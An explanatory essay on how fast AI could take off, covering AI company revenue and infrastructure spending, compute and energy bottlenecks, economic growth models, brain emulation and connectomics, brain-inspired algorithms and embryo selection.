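Anthropic's revenue has grown fast enough to keep investors interested. It rose 12-fold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, then reached $11.5 billion in a single quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, including $17 billion for the third quarter. Subtracting that and the $11.5 billion quarter leaves about $4.7 billion for the first quarter.

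| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Yearly growth if that quarter's pace had continued |
|---|---|---|
| First | about $4.7 billion | |
| Second | $11.5 billion | 36 times |
| Third | $17 billion | 4.8 times |

By the end of October, Anthropic's sales were running at about $81 billion a year. Comparing that with the third quarter suggests growth of roughly threefold a year, though the company warns that this measure differs from ordinary revenue.

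In spring 2026 Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. He asked whether Anthropic would keep growing that fast after catching up with OpenAI or slow to OpenAI's rate. The later figures suggest it has slowed, although two quarters of data are limited evidence.

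Larger companies that rent out computing power or use it themselves do much of the building. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX plan to spend up to $828 billion on data centres, chips and other infrastructure in 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). In the third quarter, all of them except Microsoft spent more on such investments than their operations brought in. Without SpaceX, the group spent over $210 billion that quarter, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

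Competition makes it hard for any company to stop buying chips, because if its rivals carry on, it will soon have a worse model and its customers can switch. Long contracts add to the pressure. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and some of the agreements require payment even if it doesn't use the capacity. About $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year after September 2026, not far below the company's current yearly sales. Governments also have a reason to help companies build faster if they fear a rival state will get powerful AI first.

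Competition also wastes some of the money. Companies keep their discoveries secret, so several pay for the same failed experiments, and chips split among five owners can't all work on one model.

### How long can spending keep doubling?

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, collected the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

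| Year | Spending | Compared with US output |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5%. The comparison is approximate because these companies spend some of the money abroad and some on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

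Spending roughly doubled in 2026, and the estimate for 2027 implies 44% growth. To see how long either rate could last, suppose spending is $0.8 trillion in 2026, while world output is $120 trillion and grows 5% a year before adjusting for inflation.

| Growth in AI spending | Years until 5% of world output | Years until 10% | Years until 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% a year | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 44% a year | 6 | 9 | 11 |
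| 20% a year | 15 | 20 | 27 |

The world spends roughly a quarter of its output on all investment, including houses, roads and factories. AI spending therefore can't keep doubling much past 2030 unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. Investors could end the growth in AI spending sooner. On 30 October 2026, worries about that spending and a weak forecast from Intel helped cut the value of companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index by more than $1 trillion.

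A slowdown in spending would slow the growth of computing power too. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. According to Todd, the price of computing usually falls about 30% a year, so each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much as the year before. If spending doubled every year, it would buy 2.9 times as much computing each year. If spending grew only as fast as the world economy, it would buy 1.5 times as much.

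This matters most if software can't accelerate on its own. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, combined with the earlier formula for growing computing power, imply that fully automated research would improve software about fourfold a year if spending doubled each year. Once spending grew no faster than the economy, software would improve only about 1.75-fold a year, compared with the threefold a year that human researchers achieved with fast-growing computing power. In that case, a takeoff would have to come before funding became scarce, or be productive enough to bring in more money.

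### What money can't hurry

Extra money speeds up AI only if there is something to buy with it. In early 2026 the rental price of AI chips, which usually falls, rose about 30% in four months, by Todd's account. A company that doubles its budget while prices rise 30% gets only about 1.5 times as much computing. Fitzgerald notes that in October Microsoft cut $5 billion from its yearly spending plan because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity.

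Electricity is probably the hardest of these limits to get around quickly. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, 1.5% of the world's electricity, and forecast about 945 by 2030. It expected AI servers' electricity use to grow 30% a year. If chips also did 40% more work per unit of energy each year, about the recent trend, computing power could grow 1.8-fold a year on that supply, well below the 2.9-fold growth that doubled spending would buy. The forecast came before the spending plans of 2026, so it may be too low. Companies can also build their own gas-fired power stations without waiting for the public grid.

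Advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory inside one component, has been another bottleneck. TSMC, the main supplier, set out to double its packaging capacity during 2025. Memory is also scarce. SK Hynix, the leading maker of the fast memory that AI chips need, said in October 2025 that it had already sold all its 2026 production. Manufacturers can add packaging lines faster than they can build chip factories. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024, so a factory ordered today would do little for a takeoff that began next year.

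None of this has to stop growth before 2030. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024), in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, estimated that by then there would be enough electricity for a training run of about $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations and enough chips for one of about $9 \times 10^{29}$. Both figures exceed the $10^{29}$ that Forethought assumes for the first AI to match top human experts. A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still judged it feasible for the trends in computing, investment and energy to continue until 2030. It listed shortages of chips or energy, a change in investors' mood and tight regulation among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

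### One project or the whole economy?

If money and chips can bring AI to human level, what happens next depends partly on whether one project can get far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky and Hanson debated this in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*.

Yudkowsky expected a local explosion, in which recursive self-improvement could carry one AI far ahead of the rest of the world before anyone could copy it. He thought the necessary discoveries might be few and deep enough for one small team to make. Human evolution was one of his main pieces of evidence. Human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same basic layout, yet people can do vastly more. This suggests that modest changes to a mind can bring large returns.

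*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) recast the question as one about returns on reinvested thought, and compared it with a nuclear reactor. If each splitting atom causes slightly fewer than one further split on average, the reaction dies out. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, the average reached 1.0006, and the output doubled about every two minutes. A small improvement could likewise take a laboratory from slow to very fast progress. The comparison explains how a threshold works but doesn't show whether AI research has passed one, so later researchers have tried to measure $r$.

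Hanson agreed that growth might speed up enormously but expected many organisations to share in it. He argued that most innovation consists of many small improvements made in different places, and that companies buy or copy what they lack. No single farm or factory had taken over the world when growth sped up in the past. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he estimated that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years once farming began, and every 15 years in the industrial era. After a similar jump, an economy of firms trading with one another would double at least every three months and perhaps every week.

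Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky described the industry of 2026 very well. Leading models need data centres costing many billions of dollars, tools from hundreds of suppliers and income from thousands of customers, so a small team working alone could hardly build one, which favours Hanson's view. But a handful of companies make the leading models, and these are general systems that learned many skills together. That is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind than to a market in separate mental tools.

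The dispute also depends on how fast AI improves. If the leading company is three months ahead, in line with Amodei's estimate, and automated research makes progress 20 times as fast, its lead is equivalent to five years of progress at the old pace. A takeoff could therefore begin with several companies nearly level and end with one far ahead, unless the leader's discoveries leaked quickly.

### The case for broad automation

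In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (2025) develop a view close to Hanson's. They expect AI to spread through ordinary jobs first and to speed up growth mainly by adding workers to the economy.

Output per hour in the United States grew about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and organised research accounted for perhaps a fifth of that. Research by private firms added roughly 0.2 percentage points, and publicly funded research brings the total to perhaps 0.4. About half of the growth came from giving workers more machines and buildings. Businesses also spend some 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so most of the revenue from an AI that could do any job would come from outside research.

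Erdil and Barnett also think research is harder to automate than it looks. They took 14 tasks from an official list of what medical scientists do and judged that an AI able only to reason could do six of them. Of the five most important tasks, it could do one. The others involve handling samples, using equipment, directing people or keeping track of long projects. By the time AI can do all of that, they argue, it will already be able to do most other jobs, and the public will have lived through several waves of disruptive automation.

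They anticipate the objection that research is worth more than these figures suggest, because much of its benefit goes to people who didn't pay for it. They reply that even when research is credited with all the productivity growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, a 1% increase in research spending is estimated to raise output by about 0.3%, only half as much as a 1% increase in labour.

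This argument is strong on where AI will create the most value, but a takeoff could begin somewhere else. AI research employs a tiny part of the workforce, yet it could still be the first activity to accelerate, through the software loop. It also needs far less physical work than medicine. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed much of their coding to AI by mid-2026, long before AI could run a hospital or a building site. Erdil and Barnett reply that AI research needs computing power for experiments, and that getting more computing power means automating chip production and much of the economy behind it.

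Their disagreement with believers in a software explosion is therefore mostly about the order of events. One of the two wrote, in reply to a critic under *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* on the forum LessWrong, that he does expect AI to match or surpass people at virtually everything eventually.

A shortage of chips would slow broad automation as well. Todd estimated in spring 2026 that all the world's AI computing, running models at the level of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 2025, could do the work of only about 100 million people. The world has about 3.6 billion workers. If computing power grew 2.9-fold a year and software didn't improve, AI would take over three years to match the human workforce. In the meantime, every company that wanted AI workers would bid against AI laboratories for the same chips.

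### How replacing labour could make growth accelerate

In an ordinary economy, machines alone can't sustain growth because each new one needs people to work with it. If capital receives 35% of income, doubling a country's machines and buildings without adding workers raises output by about 27%. The next doubling takes twice as much investment for the same percentage gain.

If AI and robots could do every job, more machines would mean more workers. Output would then be

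$$Y = BK$$

where $K$ is the stock of machines, including AI, and $B$ is what each unit of it produces in a year. With a share $s$ of output invested and a share $\delta$ of the machines wearing out each year, the economy grows at the rate

$$g = sB - \delta$$

If $s = 20\%$, $\delta = 5\%$ and $B = 0.4$, growth is 3% a year, much like today's, so full automation alone needn't cause an explosion. But if better technology doubles $B$, growth rises to 11%, and a second doubling raises it to 27%. When AI also does the research that raises $B$, faster growth funds more research, and growth can keep accelerating.

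In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones found that explosive growth is possible if AI completely takes over the production of both goods and ideas, but that until then the tasks left to people can hold growth back. Their model also helps explain why two centuries of automation haven't made growth explode, through what economists call the Baumol effect. As a task is automated, its product gets cheaper and people spend a smaller share of their income on it, so a larger share of spending goes to tasks where productivity grows slowly.

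Its strength depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, $\sigma$. If AI performs part of the economy's work infinitely well, that part accounted for a share $s$ of costs beforehand, and the supply of everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

for any $\sigma$ below 1. This formula comes from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, who use it to ask how much perfect automation of software or of office work would add.

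| Work that AI does infinitely well | $\sigma = 0.3$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All thinking work (a third) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Almost everything (95%) | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, perfectly automating a third of the economy raises output by less than a fifth. The calculation assumes displaced workers stay idle, so it understates the gain if they find useful work in the remaining tasks.

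### What the growth models predict

William Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, searched economic data for signs of a coming growth explosion. He reasoned that if computers were about to replace labour everywhere, productivity growth should be speeding up, the economy should be using more capital for each unit of output, and a rising share of income should be going to the owners of capital. Most of his seven tests were negative. Capital's share of income was among the exceptions, but at the rate it was rising, an explosion was still about a century away.

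Nordhaus's data came from before the AI boom. By Wachter and Wachter's figures, the five big builders' spending rose from the equivalent of 3.3% of American private investment in 2022 to about 14% in 2026. Nordhaus was looking for this kind of change in investment, but it doesn't yet show that the new machines can replace people.

In Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025), investment buys computing power, more computing power lets AI do more kinds of task, and automating tasks raises output, part of which is reinvested in AI. With the model's standard settings, the world economy grows by more than 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. According to Potlogea and Ho's *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), growth above 30% requires automating roughly 50% to 70% of tasks.

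Some of that growth is a one-time gain that occurs over a short period. GATE's standard setting corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about 0.6. At that value, the formula above gives a rise in output of about 73% if automation performs 30% of the economy's work infinitely well, or 20% a year if this happens over three years. At a $\sigma$ of 0.3, the same automation raises output by only 17% in total.

The model's near-term predictions were badly wrong. It predicted that the world would invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, but the companies in Wachter and Wachter's table spent $0.38 trillion. It also predicted 23% growth for 2027. Critics focused on this figure, as in Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, but Potlogea and Ho also consider it extremely unlikely. They changed the model so that investors were unsure how much AI could automate, rivals benefited from a company's discoveries,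 and displaced workers couldn't change jobs. With all of these changes, the modeled economy still grew 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks, and growth became explosive near full automation.

Some critics say GATE ignores robots and slow adoption by businesses. Epoch AI itself acknowledged that the model lets AI without a body replace people in physical jobs. Other critics find it too cautious, because it leaves out technological progress outside AI and can't produce a software explosion without absurd economy-wide growth. Potlogea and Ho conclude that nobody should be confident either way. That seems right, but errors in opposite directions don't necessarily cancel, and the model can't show which is larger.

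Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to American history instead. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth in private business would have disappeared. Machines improve faster than people do, so the gain comes from moving one task after another from people to machines. They then let automation speed up research, which in turn speeds up automation. When the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth explodes if this number is above 1:

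$$\Phi = r\left(\theta_\ell + \frac{s_K}{1-s_K}\,\theta_k\right)$$

Here $r$ is the returns to research, which they set at one third for the economy as a whole. $\theta_k$ and $\theta_\ell$ measure how much new ideas improve machines and people, and $s_K$ is capital's share of income. The fraction appears because better machines raise output, which pays for more machines.

| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
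|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly gain over people at a given task | 3.6 percentage points | 9.5 percentage points |
| $\Phi$ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Infinite income | never | before 2060 |

If 3% of tasks always needed people, even the computer version would never reach infinity, and growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people improve at those tasks. If AI could eventually do every task, growth would explode in both versions. In the version where machines improve as they do in private business, though, growth would look ordinary for about 75 years first.

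The historical data behind these results are less reliable than the equations. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks companies had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic". If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, their figure for machines' yearly gain over people in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that Jones expects automation to come later than it will. The fastest case it discusses has growth reaching 13% by 2040, while Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes the tasks that resist automation. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer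 has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet people are nowhere near that much more productive. The reply is that those computers could do only a few kinds of task, however fast they became, whereas an AI that kept learning new kinds would remove the bottlenecks.

Wachter and Wachter ask how much productivity would have to rise to justify what companies are spending on AI, rather than guessing which tasks AI will take over. For the investments planned up to 2027 to break even, productivity in the AI sector must rise about 2.7-fold, which would add 5 percentage points to American output by 2030. If more such jumps followed, the addition could reach 58 points. But companies afraid of falling behind competitors may be spending more than they expect to earn back, which would make their spending weaker evidence about the future.

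All of these models measure output, which could lag far behind machine ability. An AI far better than any human researcher could exist for years while economic growth stayed at a few percent because it still depended on nurses, electricians and slow building projects. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links wouldn't limit the danger in the same way, because someone with a superhuman AI programmer could do great damage by breaking a single link, such as the financial system.

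## Could neuroscience or enhanced human minds get there first?

The routes described so far all rely on AI systems that engineers design and train. Vinge and Bostrom also listed routes that begin with the human brain. Researchers could copy a particular brain in software, use the brain's way of learning in a new kind of AI, or improve living brains through genetics or implants. Copying a brain requires an enormous amount of detail about it but, in principle, little understanding of how it thinks, while building an AI that learns like a brain requires that understanding but not most of the detail. Improving living brains may require less of either, but the result is still a person, who has to grow up, sleep and think at roughly human speed.

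### How to copy a brain

A whole-brain emulation would reproduce a brain's internal workings as well as its behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) explains the difference with the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would contain the memory itself, or report that it had none.

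The work has four stages:

1. Scanning: researchers chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image every slice, usually with an electron microscope.
2. Reconstruction: software lines up the images and traces each neuron and synapse (a connection between neurons) from slice to slice. People correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome.
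3. Modelling: neuroscientists write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs and how its connections change with experience. They set the numbers in those equations using recordings from living brains.
4. Running: a computer updates the model many times a second, while a robotic or simulated body supplies sensations and carries out movements.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, argued that nobody would need to know how intelligence arises from the brain's parts to emulate it. If a model gets every part and connection right, it should behave like the original. Their argument assumes that the workings below some level of detail don't matter to the levels above, much as a computer's logic doesn't depend on the path of each electron. If the brain has no such level, emulation is infeasible.

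### How much detail, and how much computing?

Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven possible levels of detail for a brain emulation. Experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford mostly expected an emulation to need a level between 4 and 6, though two thought early attempts might need level 8 or 9. The table gives the requirements for running one human brain at normal speed.

| Level | What the model tracks | Storage | Operations per second |
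|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 terabytes | $10^{15}$ |
| 4 | The firing of each neuron and the state of each synapse | 8,000 terabytes | $10^{18}$ |
| 5 | Electrical state of every small section of each neuron | 10,000 terabytes | $10^{22}$ |
| 6 | Concentrations of chemicals in each section as well | 1 million terabytes | $10^{25}$ |
| 8 | States of individual types of protein as well | 100 million terabytes | $10^{27}$ |
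| 10 | Every molecule | $3 \times 10^{14}$ terabytes | $10^{43}$ |

The level 5 figure comes from dividing the brain's neurons into $10^{15}$ sections and spending 1,000 operations on each section, 10,000 times a second.

These differences determine whether a finished emulation could be run as a workforce of many copies or only as one slow mind. The training chips in Forethought's example perform about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations a second, enough to run 13,000 emulations at level 4 but only one at level 5. At level 6, a single emulation would run at about one eight-hundredth of human speed.

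Zanichelli and colleagues consider memory and communication between chips the main hardware bottlenecks for modeling mammal brains. They estimate that a fairly simple model of a mouse brain needs about $10^{14}$ operations a second, which one leading AI chip can supply. But the model also needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, four to seven times what such a chip holds, so it must be split across several chips that pass signals to each other quickly.

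### The maps so far

Researchers have complete wiring diagrams only for small animals.

| What they mapped | Neurons | Year published |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | 1986 |
| Fruit-fly larva | about 3,000 | 2023 |
| Brain of an adult female fruit fly | 139,255 | 2024 |
| Brain and nerve cord of an adult male fruit fly | 166,700 | 2026 |
| One cubic millimetre of human cortex | about 16,000 cells, 104 of them fully corrected | 2024 |
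| One cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | about 120,000, a small share of them corrected | 2025 |

The female fly map came from FlyWire, a project in which scientists and volunteers corrected an AI's tracing. The male map has about 125 million connections, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. It includes the neck, so researchers can follow signals from the eyes to the legs. The male map took 44 person-years, even with AI doing much of the tracing, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. At the same rate, a mouse brain would take about 18,000 person-years and a human brain about 23 million.

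Mapping even a small piece of a mammal's brain is demanding. For *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos. They then cut the same piece of its brain into nearly 28,000 slices, with people watching the machine around the clock for 12 days in case it lost several slices in a row. Imaging the slices took five microscopes six months. The map contains more than 200,000 cells, including non-neurons, and half a billion synapses. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times as large as the piece they mapped.

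Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from $16,500 in today's money for the original worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, put the cost of imaging a mouse brain at $200 million to $300 million, and human correction at another $7 billion to $21 billion. Since then, better AI tracing has cut the cost of correcting small samples to about the cost of imaging them. If that holds for a whole mouse brain, mapping it would cost about $500 million.

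A human brain is about 2,500 times the volume of a mouse's, so mapping one at the same prices would cost over $1 trillion. The technology industry could conceivably spend that much, since it planned infrastructure spending on a similar scale in 2026. But the Wellcome plan for the mouse needed 20 microscopes running for five years. At that rate, mapping a human brain in ten years would take about 25,000 microscopes, and the images would fill more than 2 billion terabytes before compression.

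### What the wiring leaves out

A connectome made with electron microscopes shows which neurons connect, but little about the chemistry that determines what each connection does. The same wiring could behave differently depending on which receptors are at a synapse, how easily a neuron fires, and which hormones and other signalling chemicals are present. These maps also tend to miss many of the direct electrical links between cells. Two worms of the same age can differ in 40% to 50% of their synapses, so nobody knows how exact the wiring has to be.

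Recordings of brain activity could fill some of these gaps, but nobody has yet recorded every neuron in any animal's brain at once, fast enough to catch each signal. Researchers can record about 80% of the neurons in larval zebrafish, but usually only a few times a second, and some neurons fire tens of times a second. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep complete recordings of mammal brains out of reach for the foreseeable future. Modellers would therefore have to infer what a neuron does from its structure, which they would first have to learn to do in small animals.

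In 2026, the company Eon Systems showed how much a model can do without this information. Its virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean simulated dust from its antennae, and eats. The brain model, from *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024), contains about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory input to the brain model and reads a few of its output neurons to control the body.

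The details are less impressive than the video. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying commands from brain to body, and Eon used only a handful. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turned those signals into leg movements. The visual system barely affected the simulated fly's behavior, and learning and hormones were largely missing. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) acknowledges these limits and warns against treating the demonstration as proof that structure alone is enough. Futurism reports that the company hopes to emulate a mouse brain next and a human one eventually.

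*The digital sphinx* (Tuthill et al., 2026) showed how easily such a fly can mislead. Tuthill's team connected a worm's wiring diagram to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The result walked like a real fly, even though worms have no legs. Realistic walking is therefore weak evidence that a brain model is accurate. Successful predictions about particular neurons are better evidence, and Shiu's model has made some about feeding and grooming.

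Larger projects have often disappointed. The European Union's Human Brain Project began in 2013 with about €1 billion for ten years. It took over goals from an earlier attempt to simulate a rodent brain, and several of them proved harder than expected, according to an essay on the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 website. In November 2026, scientists at Stanford announced plans for a "digital twin" of the human brain, a model they will train on data collected over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. Such a model might predict brain activity well without copying anyone's wiring, which would make it a simulation rather than an emulation.

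According to a summary of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, it is increasingly plausible that scientists could faithfully capture brains of under a million neurons, such as those of flies and bees, within about a decade and for a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away. Even that estimate may be optimistic unless AI greatly speeds up neuroscience, since the fly brain still surprises researchers after two complete maps.

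### From one emulation to a takeoff

A finished emulation of a good AI researcher would be software, so a company could copy it as many times as its chips allowed. The chips in Forethought's example could run 13,000 level 4 copies at human speed, or 1,300 at ten times that speed, each doing a year's thinking in about five weeks. The copies would start with the same skills and could begin work on the same day.

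Physics limits how fast a brain emulation could run. The fastest signals cross a brain in about a millisecond, and light covers 300 kilometres in that time, so Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that the computers running a normal-speed emulation could be at most 300 kilometres apart. At a thousand times human speed, they would have to fit within 300 metres.

The first feedback loop might come from simplifying the emulation. Early versions would probably include far more detail than they needed, because nobody would know what was safe to leave out. The emulations could find out by testing altered copies of themselves. If an emulation that began at level 5 worked equally well at level 4, the same chips could run 10,000 times as many copies. That equals more than thirteen doublings of software efficiency and would require no new theory of intelligence.

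After that, the emulated researchers would face the same chip shortages and waits as AI researchers, though they would bring human research judgement to the work.

How suddenly human brain emulation arrived would depend on whether scanning, modelling or computing power was the last obstacle. If it were computing power, emulations of larger and larger animals would give people years of warning. If it were scanning or modelling, a project that solved the problem could go from simple animals to humans quite quickly. Computing has moved far ahead of neuroscience, partly because AI companies have built so many data centres, so there would probably be a hardware overhang, with more computing power available than the first human emulation needed.

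However, someone would probably use the results before then. An emulation has to accurately reproduce a whole brain, including one particular person's memories and skills, whereas an AI developer needs only the methods by which brains learn and can supply the knowledge through training. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that researchers who could efficiently simulate the cortex's circuits and learning rules might be able to use them as a general learning system. A project to copy a brain could therefore produce a new kind of AI before it finished.

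### What neuroscience has given AI

AI has borrowed from neuroscience from the start. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described simplified neurons that could carry out logic, and Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 could learn by adjusting the connections between such units. Today's neural networks still consist of simple units joined by adjustable connections.

Computer vision borrowed more specific ideas from neuroscience. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the late 1950s and 1960s that some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to edges in small patches of the visual field, and that others combine these signals over a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network based on this structure in 1980. Yann LeCun and his colleagues made a similar design practical by training it with backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error.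 Networks of this kind started the deep learning boom in 2012.

Reinforcement learning grew partly out of research on how animals learn from rewards. Its central idea is to learn from the difference between expected and actual reward. In the 1990s neuroscientists found that dopamine cells in monkeys signal much the same difference, so in this case AI helped to explain the brain. DeepMind's 2015 Atari-playing system replayed stored experiences while it learned, an idea its designers linked to activity in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory.

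AI research has drawn less on neuroscience since then. Backpropagation came from mathematics and engineering, and few neuroscientists think the brain uses it in its usual form. The Transformer's "attention" takes its name from psychology, but the mechanism came from work on machine translation. Most of the gains measured by Gundlach and colleagues and by Patel and Han came from the Transformer, larger training runs and better data, none of which required new discoveries about the brain.

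### Byrnes's case for a sudden takeoff

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies AI safety and the brain, thinks the most important borrowing is still to come. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that a fairly simple learning algorithm, much more powerful than anything in current AI, remains to be discovered. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The human cortex uses much the same learning method everywhere, whether it is learning to see, to speak or to design engines. In people born blind, for example, areas that normally handle vision help with reading Braille.
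2. Evolution could not have prepared brains for rocket science or company law, so people must learn these with general methods. Human societies also invented language, science and industry without any examples to copy.
3. A general learning method that can do all this therefore exists, and AI researchers could find a version of it.
4. A brain needs only modest computing power, so the new algorithm should too. Byrnes thinks a single gaming graphics card might be enough to run a human-level system.
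5. Once the algorithm did anything that looked impressive, only a little more research would separate it from superintelligence, perhaps between 0 and 30 person-years.

Byrnes defends the last and most surprising step by comparing two ways of learning. A language model becomes useful early because it imitates people who already know things. A system that has to work everything out for itself looks useless until its learning method works well, and by then it may be close to surpassing the people language models imitate. Most of its progress would happen before anyone outside the field paid attention. A takeoff could then be very fast even without recursive self-improvement.

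A brain-like system using $10^{14}$ operations a second, about what a good graphics card can do, would use about $10^{23}$ operations in thirty years of learning. That is a millionth of the $10^{29}$ that Forethought assumes for training the first expert-level AI. A small group could afford this training. The chips in Forethought's example could run about 130 million copies of the finished system. Training would still take time, because a learner has to build each skill on earlier ones. At a hundred times human speed, thirty years of experience would take nearly four months.

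The obvious objection is that language models keep acquiring abilities that people thought would require a different approach. Recently, for example, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic have begun completing research tasks. Reinforcement learning also lets models find solutions that no person has written down. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply certain grids of numbers in 48 steps, beating a method that had stood since 1969.

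Byrnes finds language models impressive but thinks they get most of their power from human knowledge. He expects that no amount of additional data, reinforcement learning or scaffolding will make them superintelligent. His standard is whether a group of them, starting without human knowledge, could develop a civilisation's worth of new ideas, as people did. Some people object that somebody would already have found a better algorithm. He answers that powerful methods often look unpromising until shortly before they work. Large language models went from obscurity to the centre of the industry in a few years.

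Progress since he wrote makes his prediction about language models look much weaker, but it does less to undermine his claim that a better algorithm exists. DeepSeek-V3 trained on nearly 15 trillion fragments of text, while a twenty-year-old has heard and read perhaps a few hundred million words. Evolution may account for part of the brain's advantage, but the human genome would fit in less than a gigabyte, so it can't store much of what an adult knows.

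Researchers may not find the algorithm soon. Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta has been trying to build AI from theories of the cortex since 2005, and its methods have not displaced the mainstream ones. The range of 0 to 30 person-years is a guess, and AI researchers have rarely got a new method to work at scale without a lot of engineering. If AI agents do the searching, Byrnes's route becomes part of the software route. A company that had automated its research could test thousands of brain-inspired ideas, and a discovery would then make an existing takeoff much faster instead of starting one at a small project.

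### Choosing embryos

Genetic enhancement can begin without understanding intelligence at all. A fertility clinic creates several embryos, reads their DNA, and transfers the one whose genes best predict a high score on intelligence tests. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much a child would gain over the average of its potential siblings. The expected gain in IQ points is

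$$G = i_n \times 15 \times \sqrt{\frac{v}{2}}$$

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, a measure of how widely scores spread. $v$ is the share of the variation in IQ that the genetic score can predict, and it is divided by two because siblings differ less than strangers do. $i_n$ is how far the best of $n$ random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations: 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. Shulman and Bostrom assumed in effect that the score would predict half of the variation. The last column shows the results for a less predictive score.

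| Selection | Gain in Shulman and Bostrom's estimate | Gain if the score predicts a tenth of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 4.2 points | 1.9 points |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 points | 5.2 points |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 points | 8.4 points |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 points | 10.9 points |

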